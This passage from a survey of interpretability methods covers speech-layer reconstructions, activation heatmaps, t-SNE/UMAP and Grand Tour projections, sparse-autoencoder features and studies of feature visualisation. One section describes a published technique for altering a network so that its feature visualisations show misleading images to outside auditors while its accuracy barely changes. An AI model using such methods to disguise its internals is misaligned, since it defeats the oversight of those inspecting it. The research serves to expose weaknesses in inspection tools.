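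The split starts with a dictionary of spectral patterns from the normal sounds of the place. The program reconstructs as much of the recording as it can from these patterns and treats the remainder as anomalous. Voices vary too much for a small dictionary, so some normal speech ends up in the remainder and causes false alarms. A neural network therefore refines both parts. Shoda and colleagues report that the system detects anomalies about as well as a conventional one that gives only a score. The guarantee covers only the link between the clip and the alarm. The refining network can still leave in a normal voice or distort the real event, and the guard might not recognise the mistake on hearing it. The design also can't explain an existing classifier.

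### Rebuilding speech from a layer

The methods described so far examine a single unit or decision. To get an impression of a whole layer, researchers can train a decoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the input from that layer's activations. In *What does a network layer hear?*, Li, Yuan and Lee (2019) trained one for each layer of several speech recognisers. Each decoder received only one short frame of activations at a time, which limited how much it could fill in from context.

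As Li and colleagues listened to deeper layers, the voices of different speakers became harder to distinguish. To measure this, they gave the reconstructed speech to a program that decides whether two clips come from the same person. Its equal error rate is the error at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common, so guessing gives 50 percent. On real recordings the program's rate was 3.3 percent. On reconstructions from one of the recognisers it was:

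| Layer of the recogniser | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 4.4% |
| Fourth convolutional layer | 7.2% |
| First recurrent layer | 16.5% |
| Third recurrent layer | 30.0% |
| Fifth recurrent layer | 48.1% |

They also played people two reconstructed clips from different speakers and asked which speaker matched a third clip. Most listeners could tell when the clips were reconstructed from layers up to the first recurrent layer, but errors rose steeply after that. Li and colleagues don't say how many people took part, and they used only ten sets of clips. Still, the human and automatic results agree with each other and with the Jasper study, which used a different method on a different network. The loss of speaker information with depth is therefore the best-supported finding from listening to speech recognisers.

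Background noise also faded in recognisers trained on noisy speech. By the first recurrent layer, they had mostly removed added piano music, which was still present in reconstructions from recognisers trained only on clean speech.

A decoder can mislead listeners by leaving out information that the layer contains or by adding information that it doesn't. A voice missing from the decoded sound therefore doesn't prove that the layer discarded it. If the layer contains only the words, the decoder can reduce its average error during training by producing a typical voice, and a listener would then hear a voice that didn't come from the layer.

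The risk grows as the decoder becomes more capable. In *Can you hear what I've learned?*, Tomatis (2025) used an existing decoder from a system that compresses and reconstructs audio. He trained a small "gating layer" to convert a transformer's hidden states into the decoder's input format. He compared linear, convolutional and attention-based versions of this layer on HuBERT, a speech model, and the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, which classifies sounds.

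Tomatis scored the results with KAD, which measures how closely a collection of generated clips resembles a collection of real ones. A decoder could score well by producing realistic sounds that have little to do with the hidden state it received. He also rescaled and filtered some clips afterwards, which can improve the sound without making it more faithful. A matching test, in which listeners hear one reconstruction and choose its source from several similar recordings, would be more informative. If they succeeded, the hidden state must have contained enough information to tell those recordings apart.

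### When a layer sounds like noise

The most demanding listening test in this area gives a very different impression of deep layers. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues studied two networks that recognise spoken words. They recorded the activations that a real word produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted white noise until it produced nearly the same activations. They accepted the resulting sound only if its activations matched the word's far more closely than those of random pairs of recordings match each other, and the network still gave the same answer. They call such sounds model metamers.

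Twenty listeners tried to identify the word in the middle of each two-second clip, choosing from 793 words. They did much worse with metamers from late stages of the networks, which sounded like noise. The networks recognised these metamers as well as the originals.

This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who heard speech from deep layers, but both results can be true. Many different sounds produce the same activations at a given layer:

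$$\{x : h_\ell(x) = h^*\}$$

Different sounds can produce the same activations in a layer, and the network processes them all identically from that layer on. A decoder trained on speech favours the speech-like sounds in this set. Feather and colleagues' procedure started from noise and was not biased toward speech, so it produced a noisy one. No single sound represents what the layer encodes, and a researcher who presents only the clear one makes the network seem more like a human listener than it is.

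Feather and colleagues demonstrated the effect of such preferences with an image classifier. When they added a preference for smoothness to the optimisation, people recognised more of the synthesised images, although the network was unchanged. Training networks on inputs slightly altered to fool them helped more, and in most cases made the metamers easier for people to recognise, for sounds as well as images. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than natural stimuli in every network they tested.

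### Checking clips against people and against the network

Some recent listening tests compare explanations with human judgements instead. *XSQ-AST* (2026) describes one for a network that rates the quality of synthetic speech. Participants marked the stretches that bothered them in 30 clips, so that the researchers could compare these with the moments highlighted by the network's explanation. The researchers chose clips with clearly localised faults. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out speech that is slightly wrong throughout. Even if the explanation highlights the same half-second that participants marked, the network may have responded to something in it that nobody noticed.

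*XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a test in which 20 annotators each listened to five fake speech clips and rated six written explanations per clip. They gave better ratings to explanations that drew on an analysis of the detector. But the annotators knew that every clip was fake and judged only whether the words matched the sound, so they could have given top ratings to a plausible description of a fault that played no part in the detector's decision.

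Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of HuBERT and of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They found features for events such as laughter, whispering and environmental noise, and more than half of the features recurred when they retrained from a different random start. They also intervened on the network, and had to remove 19 to 27 percent of the features to erase a concept. So a clip that illustrates one "laughter" feature may cover only a small part of what the model represents about laughter.

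Whisper sometimes transcribes speech where there is none. Aparin and colleagues changed the strength of selected features while the model ran, which cut these false detections by 70 percent with a negligible increase in word errors. This is evidence that Whisper uses those features. Even a clear recording of laughter or silence could not have provided that evidence.

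## How are activations drawn, and what do the drawings distort?

Most people who inspect activations draw them, because a screen can show thousands of numbers at once. A heatmap shows each number as a shade, which keeps all the numbers but makes patterns hard to spot. A projection shows each activation vector as a dot and is meant to place similar vectors close together. Projections are much easier to read, but they often show gaps and distances that aren't in the activations.

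### Heatmaps

The simplest heatmap is a table with inputs as rows, units as columns and darker shades for larger activations. *ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) describes one built for Facebook's engineers. A row can also stand for a group of inputs, such as all questions containing "where", and then shows each unit's average over the group. Users can sort the columns by their average activation for one class, which makes it easier to see which individual inputs follow that class's pattern.

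Shading each unit by its average activation hides variation, because a unit that outputs 1 for half the cat pictures and 0 for the rest gets the same shade as one that always outputs 0.5. *NeuralDivergence* (Park, Hohman and Chau, 2019) therefore draws a bar for each unit, with darker stretches where activations are more common. In the paper's example, someone changes one pixel of a cat photograph so that a classifier calls it a dog. The altered picture's activations fall mostly outside the dark stretches for dogs, which suggests a way to detect such attacks. But the example is illustrative, with an invented analyst and a single altered picture, and some genuine but unusual dog pictures might look just as odd.

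Kahng and colleagues interviewed three Facebook engineers and data scientists and watched them explore their own models while thinking aloud, in sessions of an hour each. One participant noticed that some very different texts produced similar activations and that some units never became active, so she decided to change the training settings. The paper doesn't report whether that helped. It also describes a research scientist called Alice who gets better models after spotting idle units, but this is a scenario based on conversations with staff. The three sessions provide only anecdotal evidence, because nobody had a task with a known answer or another tool for comparison.

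For language models, a table of raw coordinates is less useful because single coordinates need not mean anything. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, give each hidden state one cell, in a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. The cell contains the token that the hidden state makes most likely, as in the logit lens, and its shade shows the probability:

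$$P(\text{token}) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{h}{\text{rms}(h)}\, W_\ell\right), \qquad W_\ell = \left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right) W_{\text{in}} + \frac{\ell}{L}\, W_{\text{out}}$$

Here rms(h) is the typical size of the coordinates, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. $W_{\text{in}}$ compares the hidden state with the vectors the model uses for input tokens, and $W_{\text{out}}$ is the model's final step. In a model with $L$ layers, the decoder relies mostly on $W_{\text{in}}$ for early layers and on $W_{\text{out}}$ for late ones. This mixture is a rule of thumb. Users can choose a different decoder, which may put a different word in the same cell.

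Brunello and colleagues asked a small Mistral model to reverse the number 13843234. It wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping an 8 and a 3. In the column for the first wrong digit, high probabilities appeared about one layer later than for the correct digits. The cell for what layer 29's MLP had added contained an 8, so they suspected the model had computed the right digit and then lost it.

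To test this, they replaced the "3" component of a hidden state with an "8" component:

$$h' = h + (h \cdot e_{\text{old}})(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

The model then wrote 432348313, which is correct except for an extra 3 at the end. But putting an 8 into the hidden state could make the model write an 8 whatever caused the mistake. Brunello and colleagues also searched many cells for one of only ten digits, so an 8 might have turned up by chance. Running a few hundred numbers and counting how often the correct digit appears in that layer before a wrong answer would give much better evidence.

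The tool also draws a flow diagram, with wider bands for parts of the model that contribute more. By default, the width depends on the lengths of the vectors. If attention adds a vector of length 2 to a hidden state of length 8, its band gets 2/(2 + 8), or 20 percent, of the total width. Length is a poor measure of influence, though, because two long vectors that cancel out would both get wide bands despite having no combined effect.

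### Four points that don't fit on a page

To compare thousands of inputs, people usually switch from heatmaps to projections. A small case shows why these must distort. Take four activation vectors:

$$(1, 1, 1), \quad (1, -1, -1), \quad (-1, 1, -1), \quad (-1, -1, 1)$$

Any two of the four points differ by 2 in exactly two coordinates, so all six distances are $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83. In three dimensions, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical triangular faces. A flat drawing can't preserve all six distances. Three of the points can form a triangle with sides of 2.83, but the fourth would have to be 2.83 from every corner, and the only point on the page equally far from all three corners is the centre, which is 1.63 away.

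PCA keeps the two directions along which the vectors vary most. These four vectors vary equally in every direction, so the choice of directions is arbitrary. Dropping the third coordinate gives a square with sides of 2 and diagonals of 2.83, so two pairs of points look farther apart than the other four pairs. Another equally good choice puts two of the points in the same place.

The square is the best anyone can do, because for any four dots on a page the longest distance is at least 1.41 times the shortest. With more points it gets worse. Let $d$ be the shortest distance between any two of $n$ dots and $D$ the longest. Circles of diameter $d$ around the dots don't overlap, and together they fit in a region no more than $D + d$ across, so

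$$n\,d^2 \le (D + d)^2$$

For 10,000 equidistant vectors, the farthest dots must be at least 99 times as far apart as the nearest.

Long vectors are often nearly the same distance apart. If we choose vectors of 4,096 numbers at random, almost all the distances between them agree to within a few percent. Hidden states are not random, but *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) points out that many real high-dimensional datasets also have nearly equal distances between points.

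Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, measured how much flattening stretches distances in biological data, where a long list of gene activities describes each cell. In groups of equidistant cells and groups of nearest neighbours, flattening increased the ratio of longest to shortest distance by a factor of 4 to 200. Tightly spaced groups looked the same on the map as widely spaced ones.

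If its axes aren't rescaled, a PCA plot can shorten the distance between two activation vectors but never lengthen it. Dots that are far apart therefore come from vectors at least that far apart, but dots that are close together may come from vectors that differ in a direction PCA dropped.

### How t-SNE and UMAP place the dots

The most popular alternatives to PCA give up on distances and try to keep neighbours together. t-SNE first turns distances between activation vectors into shares of attention:

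$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert h_i - h_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Vector $i$ divides a total of 1 among all the others, and its near neighbours get most of it. The program sets $\sigma_i$ separately for each vector so that the shares are as spread out as they would be over a fixed number of equal neighbours. The user chooses that number, called the perplexity. The program then averages the two directions, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, and calculates a similar quantity for the dots $y_i$ on the page:

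$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l \rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

Finally, it moves the dots step by step to reduce the mismatch

$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

A term is large when two vectors are close neighbours (large $p$) but their dots are far apart (small $q$). Distant pairs have a small $p$ and each matter little, so t-SNE mostly keeps neighbours together. For the four equidistant vectors, every $p_{ij}$ is 1/12, and t-SNE gets a perfect score by drawing all four dots in the same place.

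UMAP works in a similar way. It links each vector to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, then pulls linked dots together and pushes each dot away from randomly chosen others.

Bergam and colleagues trace many of t-SNE's oddities to the fact that adding the same amount to every squared distance in the first formula doesn't change the result. Suppose a vector has two neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 4, and $2\sigma_i^2$ is 1. They get shares of 95 and 5 percent. Adding 100 to both squared distances multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels, so the shares stay the same. The second neighbour was twice as far away as the first and is now only 1.5 percent farther, but t-SNE draws the same picture.

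### Which readings to trust

Some ways of reading a t-SNE or UMAP plot are much safer than others:

| Reading | How safe it is |
|---|---|
| A dot surrounded by one class resembles that class | Usually right |
| The dots nearest to a dot are its true nearest neighbours | Mostly wrong |
| A wide gap means a large difference | Unsafe |
| A large cluster is more varied than a small one | Unsafe |
| Clusters drawn side by side are related | Unsafe without a check |
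| No outliers on the plot means none in the data | Unsafe |
| Being at the top or on the left means something | Wrong, since the axes are arbitrary |

The evidence for the first two rows comes from a dispute among biologists. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after flattening, and found that typically fewer than 14 were the same. They also wrote a program that arranges cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant kept distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, so they concluded that the shapes on such plots are arbitrary.

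Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced those scores in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, but objected that the scores measure only distances. When they guessed each cell's type from the ten nearest dots, they were right more than 90 percent of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62 percent with the elephant or a PCA plot. The cell types came from clustering the data, which could have favoured some methods, but a simulated dataset with known types gave the same result. Even so, fewer than 40 percent of the ten nearest dots were true nearest neighbours.

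Chari and Pachter largely agree with Lause and colleagues that t-SNE and UMAP shuffle vectors within a class but seldom move them into another. Chari and Pachter think this makes the plots counterproductive for exploring data, while Lause and colleagues recommend them for forming hypotheses that one then checks on the original vectors. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, likewise calls UMAP powerful for exploration but easy to misread. For activations, the position of Lause and colleagues seems right. If a plot suggests that a model separates French from German, a simple classifier on the full hidden states can confirm it within minutes.

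*Ptolemy* (2026), which uses UMAP to map data analyses, ranks closeness between points as the most trustworthy thing to read from the map. That is reasonable for judging general similarity, but not for finding which single input is most like another.

Gaps between clusters on a t-SNE plot are unreliable evidence of separation in the data because of the cancellation in t-SNE's formula. Earlier work had proved that well-separated clusters in the data appear as clusters on the plot. Bergam and colleagues proved that a perfectly clustered plot can also come from data with almost no separation. For a real dataset of 2,638 cells, they built a barely separated counterpart whose plot was nearly indistinguishable from the original. The counterpart kept the order of every cell's neighbours, so t-SNE had exaggerated a weak grouping rather than invented one. But by changing the squared distances between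 200 equidistant points by at most about one percent, they could get strikingly different plots. UMAP was just as unstable in that test.

Cluster sizes in a t-SNE plot are unreliable because t-SNE sets the Gaussian width $\sigma_i$ separately for each vector. It uses a larger $\sigma_i$ in sparse regions, so a loose group and a tight one can end up equally wide in the plot.

t-SNE's failure with outliers matters most to anyone looking for unusual activity inside a model. t-SNE gives every vector the same total similarity to the others, however far away they are, so it draws even an extreme outlier near some other point. Bergam and colleagues tested PCA and t-SNE on 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest.

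They also plotted activation vectors from the language model RoBERTa for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. When they added 1,100 distant outliers, the five clusters stayed intact and the outliers appeared inside them. Adding 220 vectors designed to be close to many articles at once halved a standard score for how well the plot separates the topics. Someone inspecting such a plot could therefore miss a large group of abnormal activation vectors, or miss a real grouping because a few vectors lie close to many others.

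Even professionals often misread t-SNE and UMAP plots. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 papers to document how often people use these plots to judge relations between clusters. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found the same habit, and also that many scientists look for clusters with PCA, which is less suitable for that task.

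### Rotating the vectors

The Grand Tour, a technique from 1985, animates the projection by slowly rotating the vectors in their full space and drawing a flat view of each position. The four equidistant points appear as a square, then as a triangle with a dot in the middle, then as three dots because two overlap. A patient viewer can work out that each shape is only one view of the same points.

*Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, 2020) applies the grand tour to small image classifiers whose last layer outputs a probability for each of ten classes. Each class has a corner on the screen, and users can drag the corners to change the view. If the network splits its probability evenly between two classes, such as sandal and sneaker, the image appears halfway between their corners. An even split among three classes puts it in the middle of their triangle.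 These positions showed that the network mostly confused sandals, sneakers and ankle boots in pairs, but confused pullovers, coats and shirts all together. UMAP separated the three kinds of shoe but did not show this difference.

A single still view can mislead here too. If four classes are at the corners of a square, an even split between the classes at either pair of opposite corners lands in the centre. Rotating the view separates the two splits.

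In any one view of the Grand Tour, a dot's position depends only on its own vector, whereas t-SNE and UMAP move all the dots when some of the data change. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger compared activations saved before and after a digit classifier abruptly learned, during training, to recognise 1s. The change was obvious in a suitable flat view but hard to find in the t-SNE and UMAP plots, where all the dots had moved. A simple chart of the errors for each digit also showed the change, so the Grand Tour is mainly useful to people who don't yet know what to look for.

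The Grand Tour can also hide rotations, which greatly change a sonification of raw coordinates. Any linear step in a network amounts to a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. Because the display rotates the vectors anyway, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger could align successive layers so that only the stretch remained visible.

The Grand Tour is harder to use on large vectors. A random flat view captures on average 20 percent of the squared length of a vector with ten numbers, but only 0.05 percent with 4,096 numbers, so nearly every view of raw hidden states would be a shapeless cloud. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger suggest first reducing the data to a few dimensions with a nonlinear method and then touring the result, which would bring back some of that method's distortions. *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (Li and Scheidegger, 2021) presents a related tool for comparing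 layers and whole models. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger use their own demonstrations to support using the Grand Tour on networks, and they didn't test whether other people see the same things.

### Putting similar units side by side

The same methods can arrange units instead of inputs. In an ordinary heatmap, the order of the units is arbitrary, so a meaningful pattern may be scattered over unrelated squares. Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, borrow a solution from brain research, where a coloured map of the head shows electrical activity at each place on the scalp. They make a map of a network's layer in four steps:

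1. For each group of inputs, such as all pictures of a 3, calculate every unit's average activation and subtract its average over all groups.
2. Use UMAP to place units with similar results close together.
3. Spread the units out evenly, with a program that treats them as particles that attract at a distance and repel when close.
4. Colour each unit red if it is more active than usual for a group and blue if less, and blend the colours in between.

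Every group then gets a round map with the units in the same places, and a viewer can compare patches of colour instead of 128 separate numbers. The third step matters because blending fills the gaps between units with colour. In a plain t-SNE layout, a few very active units next to an empty area produced a large red patch, which made it look as if most of the layer were active.

Krug and colleagues tested the maps on errors they had planted. They relabelled 90 percent of the T-shirts in the test data of a clothing picture set as trousers. The map for "trousers" that the network had apparently misclassified closely resembled the map for correctly classified T-shirts, which revealed the false labels. But a table counting how often the network answered "T-shirt" for pictures labelled "trousers" would also have revealed them, without using any activations. They also acknowledge that in another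 test, the pattern that revealed false training labels could equally mean that the network can't tell two classes apart.

Krug and colleagues then compared maps of a standard image network for photographs of people from seven racial categories. These maps were easier to tell apart than maps for seven random groups, which shows that the layer carries information related to the categories. They note that this doesn't mean a system built on the network will treat people differently. They describe the maps as readable without expert knowledge, but they did not test them with users and advise people to practise on toy examples first.

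### Features and attribution graphs

Many current displays for language models show sparse autoencoder features instead of raw units. Each feature's page on the public website Neuronpedia shows the texts that activate it most, with darker shading on the tokens where it is stronger. The page also has a histogram of the feature's activations, the output tokens it makes more or less likely, and usually a label written by another model. The shaded text is again a heatmap, but of one feature over many texts instead of many units for one input. Some feature browsers also use UMAP to lay out features as a map, and the gaps on those maps can mislead, as they can on any other.

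Attribution graphs are meant to show what a model did with its features on a particular prompt, which a feature page doesn't show. Anthropic introduced them in March 2025 and released tools for them two months later. Researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLP layers that computes with sparse features, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. For example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. The display places the active features in a grid, with tokens from left to right and layers from bottom to top, and draws the strongest contributions as lines.

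In Anthropic's best-known example, the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contains a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for another state, the model named that state's capital instead. An intervention like this is much stronger evidence of how the model reaches its answer than the graph alone.

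To keep the graphs readable, software removes the weaker features and lines, and researchers group the remaining features by hand and name the groups. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. Anything the substitute model fails to reproduce appears as separate error nodes, which have no interpretation. Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

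## Do pictures of what a neuron responds to help people predict it?

A heatmap shows how active a unit is but not what makes it active. For image networks, feature visualisation is meant to show this by generating a picture that strongly activates the unit. Since 2020, researchers have run experiments with more than 2,000 people to test whether such pictures, or simpler alternatives, help them predict what a unit will do. Nobody has tested a sonification of activations nearly as carefully.

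### How a program makes the pictures

The program starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it step by step to increase the unit's activation, as similar programs do with sound. Without further constraints, the resulting image usually looks like static. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows one such image, which a classifier labels "bell pepper" although people can't recognise anything in it.

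Much of this happens because an image contains so many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose that changing any one of them by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes the activation by 0.0001. If the program changes all of them by 0.01, each in whichever direction helps, the activation rises by about 15. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, and typically move it by about 0.04. So a faint speckle that matches the network's weights can excite a unit very strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also attribute some of the noise to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, which leave checkerboard patterns in the calculated changes, though they say they don't fully understand where the noise comes from.

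To get a recognisable picture, the program instead maximises

$$a(x) - R(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation for image $x$ and $R(x)$, the regulariser, is a penalty for images that look unnatural. Each step becomes

$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x)}{\partial x}$$

A common penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth images but also changes what the picture shows. Unit 1 of the two-pixel network outputs left minus right, so its output is highest, at 1, when the left pixel is white and the right pixel is black. If the penalty is the square of this difference, $d$, the program maximises $d - d^2$ and produces a picture with $d = 0.5$, a light grey pixel beside a dark grey one.

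Another method randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image before each step, so that the only patterns that build up are those that still activate the unit after these changes. The most realistic pictures come from limiting the search to images that a second network, trained on photographs, can produce. But some details may then come from the second network rather than the unit, as can also happen with decoders that rebuild speech.

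Instead of generating pictures, one could collect the photographs that activate the unit most strongly. Olah and colleagues argued that generated pictures better separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, for example, so photographs may not show which of the two the unit responds to.

### Which photograph excites the unit?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units in the middle of a network. They used Inception V1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. In the main version, each participant saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that excited it least, either all generated or all photographs. The participant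 then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, strongly excited the unit. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

| Reference images | Participants | Correct with photographs | Correct with generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 10 | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 23 | 91% | 72% |
| Only the single strongest | 23 | 73% | 64% |

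Participants scored close to chance without reference images, so the generated pictures helped. If we assume that people either knew the answer or guessed, the score of 82 percent with generated pictures means they knew it on 64 percent of trials, and the score of 92 percent with photographs means they knew it on 84 percent. Borowski and colleagues had included photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they helped more than the generated pictures. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered almost four seconds faster.

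People familiar with image networks did no better than people who weren't. Units that Olah and colleagues had picked out as especially easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones. Some participants found the generated pictures exhausting. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and couldn't explain how.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the two test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how networks process natural images. That is reasonable for checking a network in normal use, but it leaves open whether generated pictures would help more with strange or manipulated inputs.

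### Which covered patch matters?

If generated pictures isolate the cause of a response, they should help people predict the effect of removing that cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants were asked to choose the copy that excited the unit more, so guessing would again be right 50 percent of the time.

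Five groups of 50 online participants took a test with 18 scored questions. The group that saw no reference images got 60 percent right. The group that saw generated pictures got 67 percent, and the groups that saw photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch got 66 to 67 percent. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness can't explain the low scores.

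Even 60 percent is above chance, because people can guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky. Always choosing the copy with the main object visible gave 63 percent, without any information about the unit. People who saw generated pictures scored only about four points higher than this simple rule. The squares were all the same size, which may have made it impossible to cover exactly the relevant detail and so limited scores. But this applied to all five groups, and generated pictures showed no special advantage for understanding causes.

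### Larger models and less extreme images

There was some reason to hope that larger networks would be easier to interpret, because a network with more units might not need to represent several features with the same unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for 767 units from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people took part, and 30 reliable participants judged each unit.

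People scored about 80 percent for all nine networks when they had photographs as references. Their scores were slightly lower for some of the newest networks than for GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. Generated pictures helped less than photographs for every network, including one trained to resist tampered images, although researchers had expected such training to give clearer visualisations. The largest of the nine networks is tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about today's models, but they don't suggest that size alone helps.

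Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. Participants compared photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation with correspondingly weak ones, rather than comparing the most extreme photographs in the collection. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with generated pictures. Nothing suggested that the units behaved differently in this range, since their activations tapered off smoothly without a separate peak at the top. Extreme activations are rare when a network is in use, so the earlier scores of 80 or 90 percent overstate how well someone watching it could interpret its units.

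### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone can alter a network so that the generated pictures are completely wrong while the network behaves almost as before. Their first method starts with a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. They add a detector $E$, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that arise during feature visualisation. Three further units then combine these signals:

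$$B = \max(0,\ D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\ F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

Suppose $k$ is 100. For a photograph of a feather with $F = 8$ and $D = 0$, the detector outputs 1, so $B$ is 0 and $C$ is 8. This makes $A$ 8, the same as the original feather unit's output. For a generated image, the detector outputs 0, so $C$ is 0 and $A$ equals $D$. A program that generates images to increase $A$ therefore draws doughnuts. Geirhos and colleagues altered every unit in the last layer of Inception V1 this way, and could also make the units' visualisations show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent, because the detector was right 99.5 percent of the time.

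Their second method needs no detector, because generated pictures usually excite units far more than any photograph does. They added components that stay at zero for photographs and become active only when excitation exceeds the range photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer of another classifier then had nearly identical visualisations, and its accuracy didn't change. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) found similarly exaggerated responses in a model that predicts human brain activity. Images generated for a brain region that responds to faces raised its predicted activity about four times as much as a photograph of a face did.

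Few networks are likely to contain such tricks. They matter most to a regulator or other outside auditor inspecting a model whose developer might want to disguise it.

Geirhos and colleagues also studied an unaltered Inception V1. For units in its last layer, such as the one for cats, they compared the activations that generated pictures and photographs produced in all the earlier layers. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and two photographs of different classes scored 0. In the first two-thirds of the network, generated pictures scored around 0 against photographs of the same class, and similarity rose only in the last third. Generated pictures therefore activate the final unit largely through different processing in the earlier layers than photographs do, which may be one reason they help people less. However, the comparison covered only last-layer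 units and one visualisation method.

### What the theorem rules out

Geirhos and colleagues then asked what a viewer could conclude from a perfect visualisation. Suppose the viewer knows exactly which images excite a unit most and least, and the activation for each. If the viewer predicts that a new image's activation will be halfway between those two values, the error is at most half the range. They proved that for neural networks in general, including trained ones, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error.

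Two very simple units with brightness values $l$ (left) and $r$ (right) as inputs are enough to see why:

$$f(l, r) = 0.1 + 0.9\,l - 0.1\,r$$

$$g(l, r) = 0.9 + 0.1\,l - 0.9\,r$$

$f$ and $g$ both reach their maximum of 1 when the left pixel is white and the right one is black, and their minimum of 0 for the reverse, so their visualisations are identical. But for an all-white picture, $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.1, so a viewer can't tell from the visualisations whether the activation will be high or low.

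The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so pictures may still help in practice. It concerns the worst case among all the functions that fit what the viewer knows, and units in real networks may rarely be that hard to predict. Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better than chance with generated pictures. The theorem also assumes that the viewer sees only the two extremes. Adding the all-white picture and its activation would be enough to distinguish $f$ from $g$. Photographs that produce moderate activations can help in the same way, though Geirhos and colleagues warn that people can manipulate a network to make example photographs misleading too.

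### Testing what a picture suggests

Olah and colleagues disagree with Geirhos and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation would not give a satisfactory understanding by itself and that researchers should combine it with other tools. Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it.

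*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough example of this approach. It studied units in Inception V1 whose generated pictures show curves, and tested in several ways the hypothesis that each unit detects curves at a particular angle. For one unit, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into four groups, including "curve" and "unrelated", without seeing how strongly each image activated the unit. The groups matched the activation levels well. Many of the images that activated the unit most were clocks, so someone who saw only the photographs might have called it a clock detector.

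The researchers also drew their own curves, varying the angle, radius and colour. Some drawings raised the activation 24 standard deviations above its average, and the response depended strongly on angle but hardly on colour. They made the drawings without feature visualisation, so the results are independent evidence for the hypothesis. Another check, which highlighted faint curves in images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated, is less independent because it used feature visualisation.

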